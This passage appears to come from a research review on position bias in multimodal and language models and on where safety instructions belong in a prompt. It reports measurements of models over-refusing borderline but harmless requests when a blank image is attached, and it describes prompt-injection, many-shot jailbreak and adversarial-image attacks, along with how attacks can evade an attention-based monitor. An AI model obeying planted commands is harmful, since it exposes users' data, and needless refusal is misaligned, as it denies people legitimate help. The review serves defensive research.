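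The form of the answer can also create a bias that looks like a preference for a position. If a model must reply "3" to select the third image, it may favor or avoid the label "3" rather than the third position. Xian and colleagues replaced the numbers with letters, Roman numerals and words, and LLaVA-OneVision remained strongly biased in every format. When it chose among four images using words, it answered "first" most often and was right only 0.5% of the time when the third image was the match. The bias is therefore not specific to one set of labels, but the model may still prefer particular labels within each set. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) describes a stricter control for multiple-choice questions, in which the model sees one option at a time and answers only yes or no.

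### Does attention predict the answer?

Yao and colleagues compared attention maps from the fourteenth layer of Qwen2-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, where attention between text and images was most concentrated. The chart with the answer received the most attention when it came first, less when it came last, and least in the middle. They take this as support for the U-shape, but neither model's accuracy on charts follows that order. Qwen2-VL did poorly with the chart in the middle, as the attention maps would suggest, but it did best with the chart last. Llama did worst with the chart last.

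Xian and colleagues' caption-matching task is a much larger test. With eight candidate images, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh in 49% of cases and never chose the fourth, so it was right 98.9% of the time when the match was seventh and 0% of the time when it was fourth.

The researchers then ignored the model's answer and chose the image that received the most attention from the last token of the prompt. They also tried this after dividing each image's attention by the average for its position. The table compares the accuracy of these methods on 1,000 examples per setting, with distractor images that were either random or visually similar to the match:

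| Setting | Model's answer | Raw attention | Corrected attention | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images, random | 67.5% | 91.1% | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| 8 images, random | 31.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
| 4 images, similar | 49.6% | 42.4% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 images, similar | 24.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% | 55.3% |

With eight random images, corrected attention identified the matching image in 87% to 96% of cases, whatever its position. Attention therefore contained the information the model needed, but the model still often answered incorrectly. Predicting the model's answers from corrected attention would have missed nearly all of the position bias.

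Raw attention has its own position bias. With four similar images, it identified the match less accurately than the model's answer did. Correcting for position raised its accuracy by 22 points.

The full calibration uses attention to correct the answer. The researchers use the same five rotated examples that supply the attention averages to calculate the probability the model gives to each position *j* when the match is at position *i*. They then divide the probability of the correct position by a constant that represents the effect of recognising the right image, which leaves an estimate of the bias, $P_{\text{bias}}(j \mid i)$.

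For a new question, the match's position is unknown, so the method estimates it from the corrected attention in the two layers that attend most to the images. If $\pi_k$ is the estimated probability that the match is at position *k*, the corrected score for position *j* is

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{P_{\text{model}}(j)}{\sum_k \pi_k \, P_{\text{bias}}(j \mid k)}.$$

Suppose a model choosing between two images gives the second a probability of 0.7 when the first is the match and 0.9 when the second is. The method then sets the constant to 0.9/0.1, or 9. When the first image is the match, the bias values are 0.3/9 = 0.033 for the first image and 0.7 for the second. When the second is the match, they are 0.1 and 0.9/9 = 0.1. On a new question, the model gives the first image 0.3 and the second 0.7, but attention gives the first image a 90% chance of being the match. Weighting the bias values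 by the chances from attention gives denominators of 0.04 and 0.64. Dividing the model's probabilities by these gives scores of 7.5 and 1.1, so the method switches to the first image. If attention had instead given the second image a 90% chance, the scores would have been 3.2 and 4.4, and the answer would have stayed the same.

The method works well on this task, but its success doesn't show where in the model the bias arises. Xian and colleagues believe that a positional preference overrides correct attention when the model produces its answer. But they averaged attention over all heads in the chosen layers, so a few heads that favour certain positions could still be responsible. The difference between attention and answers also varied across six other tasks with several images. Choosing by corrected attention raised accuracy from 35.0% to 86.0% in detecting forged images, but changed it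 by between −0.8 and +3.5 points on the other five tasks.

Studies of single images also find that models can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), deeper layers attended more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, whether or not the answer was correct. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details of altered pictures, such as those of three-legged animals, but still miscounted.

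Attention does have some predictive value, however. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, models' attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34. But even in the quarter of cases where the correct option got the most attention, the models were right only 35.7% of the time.

### What would show that attention causes the bias?

*Lost at the End* gives causal evidence that position changes the model's answer, because its prompts differ only in where one passage appears. To show that attention causes this effect, researchers would have to change the attention while keeping the prompt the same.

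For example, researchers could put the correct passage last and reduce the attention that later tokens give to the first passage. If attention causes the bias, the model should copy from the first passage less often, and increasing attention to another passage should give that passage a similar advantage. The same reduction applied to a randomly chosen passage should have much less effect, and the model should still answer normally when it has only one passage. If either of these controls fails, the change may simply have damaged the model.

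Gupta and colleagues blocked and amplified attention to different parts of a prompt and saw large changes in the answers, but they didn't test whether this removed a position bias. Changing the attention mask between images makes accuracy more even across positions, but it also changes what information each image's tokens contain, and it can lower accuracy. When Xian and colleagues let LLaVA-OneVision attend in both directions, its accuracy with four random images fell from 67.5% to 59.7%, which they attribute to the model never having trained with such a mask.

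A full test would also have to separate the effects of sequence order, positional encoding and list numbering, because the first passage in *Lost at the End* comes first in all three. Researchers could change the printed numbers without moving the passages, or change the position numbers in the encoding while keeping the order and the mask. If the advantage followed the printed number, the model would be treating the list as a ranking, and changing its attention to early tokens would not address the cause.

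## What security risks does the position bias create?

Position bias could create three security risks. Untrusted material could gain influence by being placed early, an input could appear in a position it never occupied during safety training, or other input could draw attention away from the safety instruction. There is some evidence for each risk, but very little of it shows that early placement is the cause. How serious the risks are also depends on who can put material where, which the operator largely decides.

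### Who controls which part of the prompt?

Suppose an advice service runs an assistant that answers questions about letters. A tenant uploads a photograph of a letter from the landlord and asks how much notice it gives. The service's software adds three passages from the web. With invented lengths, the prompt looks like this:

| Part | Who wrote it | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | Nobody (the software inserts it) | 1 | 1 |
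| System prompt | Operator | 200 | 2–201 |
| Photograph of the letter | Landlord | 576 | 202–777 |
| Question | Tenant | 24 | 778–801 |
| Three web passages | Website authors | 900 | 802–1,701 |

The attention sink normally forms on the opening marker, so outsiders can't control it by writing text. Only the operator can write in the next 200 positions. The landlord wrote the words in the photograph the tenant chose, so third-party text begins at position 202.

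A different design would change these positions. Without a system prompt, the landlord's letter would start at position 2. If the software pasted the web passages into the system prompt above the operator's rules, the website authors' text would start there instead. The letter also stays at position 202 throughout a long conversation, while the tenant's latest question may come thousands of tokens later.

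Security researchers usually assign trust by source, not by position. *CausalArmor* (2026) treats the system prompt, policies and tool descriptions as trusted and text from external sources as untrusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly treats an email from an external sender as untrusted. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a document supply evidence for an answer but give its instructions no authority. When they converted the same documents from text to page images, the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed planted commands fell from 74% to 5% for commands to add a line to its answer, but only from 99% to 78% for commands to replace the answer. So whether a model obeys a planted command can depend heavily on the type of command and on the document's form, even when its wording is the same.

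Photographs of ordinary scenes can also contain text written by other people, such as the words on a sign. According to *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), models with better perception respond more to this text, whether it is helpful or misleading.

### Does an early slot help untrusted material?

The best evidence that it does comes from retrieval, where models often copy wrong answers from the first passage in the list. In the tenant's prompt, this would favour whoever wrote the first web page, even though that passage doesn't begin until position 802.

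But the wrong passages in those experiments were ordinary encyclopedia text, not attacks. An attacker who wants the assistant to repeat a false fact might get the same advantage by placing it first. Placing a command first might not give the same advantage, because a command works by overriding the task and doesn't have to compete with similar passages as a source for the answer.

Experiments with planted commands in files and documents show no consistent advantage for early positions. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a small test on ten code repositories, compliance with the commands fell from 8% at the start of a file to 2% at the end for one format, but rose from 6% to 20% for another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted text worked far better in the body of a document than at either end for Kimi K2.6, while position had only a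 modest effect for GPT-5.5. If models simply favoured whatever came first, commands at the start should have worked best in every case. However, the start of a file may not be early in the model's context, because an agent may already have read a lot by the time it opens the file.

The kind of file matters too. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running GPT-5.4 followed the same planted instruction on average 2.6 times as often in documentation files as in code or data files. They think agents trust some parts of their environment more than others. If agents tend to open documentation first, a preference for early tokens could explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

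### What if an input appears in an unfamiliar place?

Safety training usually uses a fixed prompt structure, and a model may be less safe when the structure changes. Shayegani and colleagues tested three open vision-language models and found that harmful output generally rose when the image came later in the prompt than it had in training. Training on varied structures largely removed the effect.

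This is the opposite of what we would expect if images had more influence when they came early. Unfamiliar structure is a better explanation, but a bias toward recent tokens could also contribute, since a later image is closer to the answer. To separate the two, researchers could compare models trained with the image first and models trained with it last. If unfamiliarity is the cause, moving the image from its trained position should weaken refusals in both. If recency is the cause, both should refuse less when the image comes last.

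In most chat services, software fixes the order of the prompt's parts and users can't change it. The risk is greater for open models that people run themselves, and for applications whose developers assemble prompts differently from those used in training without realising that this could affect refusals.

### Can other input draw attention away from a safety instruction?

Any token added to a prompt takes some attention from the others. In the earlier street photograph example, if attention were spread evenly, the 40-token system prompt would receive 40/49 (82%) of it without the image and 40/625 (6%) with it. Real attention is far from even, but the example shows that an image can take attention from a safety instruction without containing anything harmful.

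*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reports that successful attacks with altered images coincided with about 80% less attention to the system prompt and the markers around it. This is consistent with the model failing to retrieve its safety instruction. But an image that changes attention also changes other things inside the model, so the drop alone doesn't show why the model stopped refusing.

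The drop may not even have affected the instruction, because the total includes attention to the first token. In the earlier example, the first token received 45 of the system prompt's 50 percentage points. An 80% drop would remove 40 points, which could all come from the first token, leaving the instruction's 5 points unchanged.

An attack can also succeed while the model's attention stays where it should be. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tested five text-only models and found that adversarial text wasn't consistently more effective before or after the request. They also found that when it came before, attacks could succeed while most layers attended mainly to the request. One possible reason is that the request's tokens already carried information from the adversarial text. A monitor that only checks whether the model attends to the request could therefore miss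 the attack.

### How does an irrelevant image change refusals?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that blank images made refusals much more common in several models. This is evidence against the idea that images weaken safety by taking up attention, because in that case even a blank image should make a model less cautious.

The researchers sent each request once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. Every request in a test got the same image file, so the image carried no information about any particular request. They added no safety instruction or other defence, which means that the refusals came from the models' training or, for models hosted by a company, possibly from the company's own filters. Each set had 100 requests. The borderline ones were harmless questions that sound dangerous, and another language model judged the answers.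 The table shows the percentages without and with the blank image:

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
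| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

In four of the eight models, the blank image caused many more refusals of borderline requests but mostly did not affect neutral ones. The first borderline set covered only deception and harassment, so the researchers repeated the test on three of the hosted models with 300 requests from ten topics. Refusals rose by 52 points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

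The extra caution prevented some harmful answers but also caused many wrong refusals. For Claude, the image prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 51 more refusals per 100 borderline ones. If 1% of requests were harmful and the rest were borderline, a harmful answer would have to be about 280 times as bad as a wrong refusal (99 × 51/18) for the harm prevented to equal the harm caused. Ordinary traffic also contains many neutral requests, for which Claude's refusal rate didn't change, so the real figure could be much lower.

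Pixtral showed the opposite effect and answered far more harmful requests when given the blank image. So did LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose rate rose from 37% to 76%. The effect was inconsistent even within the Qwen family, where borderline refusals rose by 8, 1 and 28 points in three successive generations. Results from one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern. Five of the ten models it tested refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests, whether the requests came with a harmful image, a blank image or no image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 86% without an image and 88% to 99% with one, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 91% to 77% with a harmful image. These shifts are smaller than those for borderline requests, partly because refusal rates this high have little room to rise.

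### What must a claim about position rule out?

Zhang and colleagues never varied the image's position, so their results can't show whether an early image has more effect than a late one. But their controls show that rearranging a prompt can change refusals for many reasons besides position.

An image makes the prompt longer, so the researchers tested whether length explained the effect by adding about as many tokens of harmless filler to the text as the image would add. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of borderline requests both without any addition and with about 2,310 tokens of filler, but it refused 86% with a blank image of similar length. Neither prompt length nor the number of tokens competing for attention can explain that difference.

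They also tested whether mentioning an image was enough to increase refusals. A system message that mentioned an image, worded to be true whether or not one was attached, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 51% to 59%, which could be chance. Attaching the image while keeping the message raised them to 79%, and no request went from refused to answered.

Image features irrelevant to the request also affected how often some models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 16 points more often with a large blank image than with a small one, while GPT-4o mini refused about equally often with all the images. A test of position therefore has to use the same image, at the same resolution, in each position.

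The hosting service is another possible cause. The researchers ran Gemma 3 12B through a commercial host and on their own servers, and the refusal rates differed by at most 3 points. The blank image added only 7 points in that model, so the test is weak evidence about larger effects. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence because it showed a large effect on the researchers' own servers with no filter. They had chosen it from five open models because its effect was large, but the increase persisted in three separate runs, at 32, 28 and 29 points.

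Text in the system prompt can also change refusal rates by itself. When the system message contained an instruction to disregard the image, the increase in refusals shrank only from 54 to 42 points in Claude and from 30 to 23 in GPT-4o mini. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank image had hardly changed the refusal rate, refusals rose from 15% to 47%. In a follow-up test on that model without an image, refusals rose from 14% to 24% when the system message contained only an instruction to respond to the text of the request, and to 40% when it also contained an instruction to disregard any attached file.

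Adding a safety instruction could increase refusals no matter where it is placed. To show that position matters, researchers would have to compare the same instruction in different places, using the same image and request, and test a neutral instruction in each place as a control. They would also have to repeat the comparison for every model and count wrongly refused requests as well as harmful answers.

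## Where in the prompt should a safety instruction go?

The best place seems to be after any untrusted material, close to the answer. In three trials, the same safety text stopped at least as many attacks at the end of a prompt as at the start, and in two of them it stopped far more. But putting it at the end sometimes made the model's ordinary answers much worse. All three trials used prompts without images, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts with photographs or scanned documents.

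### Moving the same text

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a written explanation of prompt injection before and after a retrieved email. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did the same with a few learned vectors that don't correspond to any words. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of a sample refusal.

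The table of attack success rates also includes UniGuard, a defence for vision-language models (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *UNIGUARD*). UniGuard puts its text at the end of the prompt, and the paper's main results don't compare positions.

| Trial | Model | Input | Attack | Safety text | No defence | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Text only | Command in an email | Explanation of prompt injection | 98.4% | 98.2% | 63.4% |
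| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Text only | Command in a document | Five learned vectors | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Text only | 32 harmful examples, HarmBench requests | Sample refusal | 63.5% | 58.0% | 4.2% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Text only | 32 harmful examples, AdvBench requests | Sample refusal | 74.8% | 69.0% | 4.5% |
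| Oh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Text and image | Altered image with toxic text | One-sentence instruction | 81.6% | Not compared | 67.4% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the attacks and the scoring differ between trials.

Google's trial most closely resembles how a developer would use an ordinary safety instruction. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email containing a command to send the user's passport number to an attacker. The researchers generated these commands automatically, using one program to rewrite the text and another to score how close it came to working. They report the success rate of the best one.

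The explanation, about 88 tokens long, described what a prompt injection is and how to treat untrusted data. It made practically no difference when placed at the start, in the system instruction (Google's name for the system prompt). When placed after the email as an additional system instruction, it lowered the attack success rate by 35 percentage points. Adding one example of an attack and the right response to it there lowered the rate to 19.8%. The researchers didn't test that combination at the start, but none of the three sets of examples they tried at the start brought the rate below 89.6%.

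Putting text at the end of the prompt made the model's summaries of harmless emails worse. An automatic rater scored them at 0.287 without the defence, but at 0.20 and 0.12 in the two variants with text at the end. Putting examples in the system instruction barely changed the score, which was 0.283.

How poorly safety text works at the start of the prompt also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues gave two models examples, apparently in the system instruction. The examples lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack from 98.2% to 14.6% in Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model, but only from 97.6% to 89% in Flash. The researchers suggest that a more capable model makes better use of the examples.

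### A refusal before and after a harmful conversation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a real one. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds an exchange in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They put this exchange before the attacker's examples, among them, or after the real question.

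On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, attacks succeeded in 58.0% of cases with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. On AdvBench, a similar collection, the figures were 69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5%. Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads a conversation toward harmful content, had success rates of 71.5%, 55.8% and 0% on HarmBench with the refusal in the same three positions.

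These results show no sign of a U-shape, in which the model would use text at the start and end of the prompt better than text in the middle. The refusal worked no better at the start than in the middle.

However, a sample refusal differs from an instruction. When it is at the end of the prompt, the model answers right after it, and language models tend to continue patterns. A plainly worded rule might benefit less from being moved to the end.

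With the defence in place, the models still answered most harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.8% on school mathematics problems with the refusal at the end and 78.1% without it. It wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests in one test, up from 9.0%. The largest increase in wrong refusals was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.6% to 3.2% in another test.

The rates without a defence are less certain than those for the three positions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report Llama's 63.5% once for 32 harmful examples and once for 64. If 64 is correct, we can't tell from the table how much placing the refusal at the start helped. The comparison between start, middle and end doesn't depend on this figure.

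### Learned vectors work better at the start

DefensiveTokens look like ordinary tokens to the model, but each is a list of numbers that training has chosen. Chen, Wang and colleagues left the model's own parameters unchanged and adjusted only these vectors to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x, y) = -\log p_{\theta,t}(y \mid [t; x]),$$

where *t* is the vectors, *x* the prompt, *y* the desired answer and *θ* the model's fixed parameters. The loss is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Half of the training prompts contained a planted command, and *y* was the model's own answer to the same prompt without it. The vectors therefore learned to make the model respond as if the command weren't there.

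The researchers put the vectors before the BOS token, then trained others for the end of the prompt. They tested both in Llama-3.1-8B on 208 prompts with planted commands. To measure how useful the model remained, they used its win rate, the percentage of cases in which a judge model preferred its answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo:

| Number of vectors | Win rate, start | Win rate, end | Attack success, start | Attack success, end |
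|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1% | 29.1% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 28.4% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 29.0% | 14.6% | 0% | 0% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues call the start far better, which is true of usefulness but not of security. Five vectors at the end stopped every attack, and the 0.5% success rate at the start is only one attack in 208, so security was essentially the same in both positions. The perfect resistance at the end is not much of an achievement, though, because the model's win rate had fallen by more than four fifths, which left it of little use.

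The trial shows that one unusual defence can work from the start of the prompt, and that moving it to the end damages the model. It doesn't contradict the other two on security.

### Comparisons that also change the wording

Google's researchers also compared two defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One put an explanation of prompt injection, with examples, before the untrusted material, which was a calendar invitation. The other put a warning after it, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. Shi and colleagues tested three methods of writing attacks, first without adapting the attacks to the defence and then with the defence in place while they improved them. The table gives the attack success rates:

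| Attack method | Explanation before | Warning after | Explanation before, adapted attack | Warning after, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 46.2% | 5.8% | 59.8% | 8.4% |
| Beam Search | 34.4% | 0.2% | 66.6% | 0% |
| TAP | 67.6% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 10.8% |

Actor Critic and TAP write attacks in natural language, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens.

The researchers consider position the main difference between the two defences, but the wording also differed. The warning forbade exactly what the attacker wanted, while the explanation was about prompt injection in general. The Gemini 1.5 trial used the same text in both positions and found a smaller effect of position, so wording probably accounts for a good part of the gap between these two defences.

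Such a specific warning could also stop the assistant from giving private information to someone the user trusts, and the researchers expect it to work less well against attacks with several steps. But it cut the TAP attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, a newer model trained against prompt injection.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested two plain-language defences that make a similar comparison possible. "Reminder" follows the user's task and tells the model to ignore any commands in the data that comes next. "Sandwich" comes after the data and repeats the user's task. These are the average attack success rates over four text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, calculated from the results for each model:

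| Benchmark | No defence | Reminder, before the data | Sandwich, after the data | DefensiveTokens, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 75% | 59% | 68% | 2% |
| SEP | 80% | 74% | 64% | 4% |
| TaskTracker | 27% | 27% | 11% | 0.2% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40% | 33% | 40% | 11% |
| InjecAgent | 27% | 33% | 13% | 5% |

The sentence after the data did better on three benchmarks and the one before it on two. On InjecAgent, which tests whether a model calls a malicious tool, the sentence before the data even made attacks more successful on average. Again, the two sentences differ in content as well as position, since one warns against commands and the other restates the task.

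Neither sentence gave much protection against an attacker with full access to the model. When the researchers optimised the attack text token by token against each defence, the attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases with either sentence in every model, compared with an average of 49% with DefensiveTokens.

### Instructions in the system prompt can still work

A safety rule at the start of the prompt can help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested two kinds of system prompt on text-only models. The role prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the task prompt defines its task as giving safe answers. The researchers used six well-known jailbreaks to try to get the models to answer harmful requests from AdvBench.

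Both system prompts helped all five models in the main comparison. In Qwen3-8B, the share of safe answers rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with the role prompt and 93.1% with the task prompt. In Llama-2-7B, it rose from 86.5% to 95.5% with the role prompt and 92.7% with the task prompt. In these tests, little text separated the system prompt from the answer, and the prompt contained no retrieved documents or long run of harmful examples.

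The researchers then added three sample exchanges, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They conclude that examples strengthen the role prompt and weaken the task prompt, but the evidence that examples strengthen the role prompt is thin. They left Qwen3-8B-Think, a reasoning model that got worse, out of the averages for the role prompt but included it in those for the task prompt. With all five models in both averages, the harmless examples changed the share of safe answers by +0.1 points for the role prompt and −6.6 for the task prompt, and the sample refusals changed it by −0.9 and −8.7. The researchers' own averages over four datasets are negative for both prompts, at −0.6 to −0.9 for the role prompt and −3.0 to −4.0 for the task prompt.

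The role prompt seems to tolerate added examples better than the task prompt, but position can't be the reason. Wang and colleagues define the system prompt as always coming first, followed by the examples and then the request, so both prompts occupy the same place. Yet they attribute the role prompt's robustness to its early position and the task prompt's losses to examples that push it toward the middle, which could happen only if the examples came before it.

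They also present a theorem on the "initial token advantage", which states that the total attention a token at position *i* gathers over *L* layers satisfies

$$\text{CumAttn}(i) \propto \prod_{l=1}^{L} \Bigl(1 + \sum_{j>i} A^{(l)}_{j,i}\Bigr),$$

where $A^{(l)}_{j,i}$ is the attention that token *j* gives to token *i* in layer *l*. They offer only a sketch of a proof, which relies on the fact that more tokens can attend to an early token than to a late one.

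The formula alone doesn't show that earlier tokens have an advantage. Suppose a prompt has three tokens. The second gives 0.1 of its attention to the first, while the third gives 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. In each layer, the first token gets a factor of 1.2 and the second a factor of 1.8. After three layers, the products are 1.7 and 5.8, so the second token is well ahead. Early tokens do gain influence as layers accumulate under certain conditions, but this theorem adds little to the evidence for that. The experiments also never varied the instruction's position.

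### What changes when the prompt contains an image?

UniGuard adds a fixed pattern of noise to the image and a short text after the user's words. The text is either a sequence of tokens chosen by an algorithm or a plain sentence telling the model not to include harmful content. Developers can move the text, for instance to before the user's words, according to Oh and colleagues.

They tested it on LLaVA-1.5, using images altered to provoke harmful output together with text likely to provoke toxic replies. An attack counted as successful if automatic scoring found the answer toxic, threatening or otherwise abusive:

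| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Plain sentence only | 67.4% |
| Optimised text of 16 tokens only | 56.2% |
| Image noise only, strongest setting | 38.8% |
| Image noise and plain sentence | 25.7% |
| Image noise and optimised text | 25.2% |

The plain sentence helped on its own, but the noise helped far more, so we can't treat the overall result of about 25% as evidence for putting a safety instruction at the end of the prompt.

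Even the drop from 81.6% to 67.4% is hard to interpret, because many of the text prompts were unfinished sentences for the model to continue. Any sentence added after such a fragment might interrupt the continuation, whatever it says, and the main results include no neutral sentence as a control. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about images, from 82.0% to 77.2% with the plain sentence but only to 81.8% with optimised text.

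These results are mainly of historical interest, because LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and attacks have changed. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) groups UniGuard with lightweight defences that it describes as sensitive to distribution shift, meaning they work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop them. This criticism applies to the method as a whole, not to where its text is placed.

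FlowGuard, Yeon and colleagues' own defence, detects attacks without a safety instruction. It compares the model's predictions for the first word of its answer given only the text, only the image (with a neutral request to describe it) and both together. An unusual relation between the three predictions suggests an attack. They report that FlowGuard lowered the success rate of attacks it hadn't trained on from more than 90% to less than 15%.

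When a prompt includes images, "the end" can also mean several places. In the tenant's assistant example, a rule right after the photograph of the landlord's letter would come after any command in the letter but before any command on the web pages. Only a rule after the last web passage would come after both the letter and the web pages.

The text-only trials are a reason to try that last position, but a vision-language model could behave differently. It may have been trained on prompts where the question, not an operator's rule, follows the image. Shayegani and colleagues found that moving an image away from its trained position could weaken refusals. Moving a safety rule could also produce a prompt structure unlike those in training.

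### Why do learned vectors and plain sentences behave differently?

A DefensiveToken is a vector much larger than any in a sentence a developer could write. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values of its entries add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token. Chen, Wang and colleagues think this difference in size is why ordinary words can't have the same effect.

In the same model, five DefensiveTokens lowered the attack success rate on AlpacaFarm from 69.2% to 0.5%, while the plain reminder lowered it only to 29.8%. An automatic search for better wording, guided by GPT-4o feedback, lowered it to 15.9%, but the win rate also fell from 29.1% to 20.9%. The success of these vectors at the start of the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a plain instruction should go there.

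The causal mask prevents vectors at the start from attending to the tokens that follow. The paper's suggested explanation for the advantage of the start assumes that they can, so it can't be right as stated.

The causal mask suggests another explanation. When the vectors are at the start of the prompt, nothing comes before them, so their keys and values are the same in every prompt. All later tokens can attend to them, and training can find a fixed influence that works for many tasks. At the end, they sit at or near the position where the model predicts its first word. Vectors that large could easily overwhelm the information about the user's request, which would explain the collapse in usefulness. Researchers could test this by limiting the size of the vectors at the end and checking whether the win rate recovers.

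An ordinary sentence at the end wouldn't overwhelm the request this way, but it could still make the answer worse by giving the model something else to respond to, as may have happened with Gemini's email summaries.

### Is it the distance from the answer, or what comes in between?

A rule at the end of the prompt is closer to the answer and has no hostile text after it. These two conditions usually occur together, so the trials can't separate their effects.

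In the many-shot results, moving the sample refusal from the start to the middle lowered the success rate on HarmBench by 15.5 points, and moving it from the middle to the end lowered it by another 38.3 points. Some harmful examples and the harmful question still follow the refusal when it is in the middle, but nothing follows it at the end. The larger second drop would be consistent with the last relevant text carrying the most weight, but a strong bias toward recent tokens could also produce it.

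Researchers could use harmless filler to test whether a safety rule's distance from the answer matters more than whether hostile text follows the rule. They would put the rule after the attack, then insert several hundred neutral tokens between the rule and the answer. The filler should weaken the rule if distance matters more, but make little difference if hostile text after the rule matters more.

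A later rule may also work better because of how attacks are worded. Many of the planted commands in the DefensiveTokens tests are to ignore *previous* instructions, so they don't cover a rule placed after them. An attacker who knew about the rule could write a command against later instructions too. When Shi and colleagues let attackers adapt to the warning at the end, TAP's success rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, though the warning still stopped most attacks.

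Chen, Zhang and colleagues have a more elaborate explanation for their results. They propose that the attacker's examples act like training on harmful data, moving the model's representation of the final question away from the region where it would refuse, and that the sample refusal moves it back. Their measurements do show the first movement. The vector of the prompt's last token shifted steadily as they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16.

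The second half of the explanation has a problem when the refusal comes after the question, because the causal mask prevents the refusal from changing the vectors of the question's tokens. The refusal can only affect the vectors of later tokens, including the one from which the model predicts the first word of its response. The defence may still work by changing that vector, but this wouldn't repair the model's representation of the question.

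### Should the instruction appear at both ends?

A natural compromise is to put the instruction in the system prompt and repeat it at the end, after any documents or long conversation. The first copy would cover ordinary requests. None of the trials above compared the same safety instruction at the start, at the end and in both places, so they can't show how much the second copy adds.

The closest evidence comes from the sandwich defence, which states the user's task before the data and again after it. Repeating the task lowered the average attack success rate from 27% to 11% on TaskTracker and from 27% to 13% on InjecAgent, but only from 75% to 68% on AlpacaFarm. The average win rate hardly changed on AlpacaFarm (29.8% without the second copy and 29.9% with it) and fell from 52.3% to 50.4% on SEP. Repetition can therefore help with little loss of usefulness, but the benefit varies a lot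 with the attack.

The extra tokens add little to the prompt's length or processing time. Google's explanation of prompt injection takes about 88 tokens, which would lengthen the tenant's 1,701-token prompt by 5%. Each example would add another 100 to 200 tokens. SafeEnd's sample refusal added about 0.05 seconds to the processing of a prompt with 64 harmful examples. The added length would grow in a long conversation if the software left a new copy after every turn, since twenty copies of an 88-token rule take up 1,760 tokens. The software could instead keep one copy and move it to the end each time.

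Placing a safety rule at the end of the prompt takes slightly more computation. A fixed system prompt at the start always produces the same keys and values, so the software can store and reuse them. The keys and values for a rule at the end depend on everything before it, so the model has to compute them for each new request.

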